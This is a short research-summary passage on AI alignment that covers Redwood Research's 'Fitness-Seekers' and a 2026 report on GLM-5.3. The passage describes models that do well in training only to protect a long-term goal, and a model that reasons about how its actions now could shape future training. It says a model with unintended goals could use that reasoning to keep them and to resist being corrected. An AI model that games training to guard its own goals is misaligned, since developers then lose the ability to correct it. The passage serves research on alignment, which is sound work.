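Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives for doing well in training. It also considers a model with its own long-term goal, which does well in training only to protect that goal. Its single goal applies everywhere, so varied training might favour such a model too. But the model has to keep working out that doing well serves its goal, and *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this extra reasoning might fade if training never requires it.

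A model that acts to protect its goals might even turn down reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this language model sometimes considers, unprompted, how training might reinforce what it is about to do. In some cases it reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account in deciding what to do. The goals it protects in these examples seem to be the ones its developers intended, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to keep those. It would then be influencing its own training without seeking reward, like the planner that avoids its user to protect its present settings.
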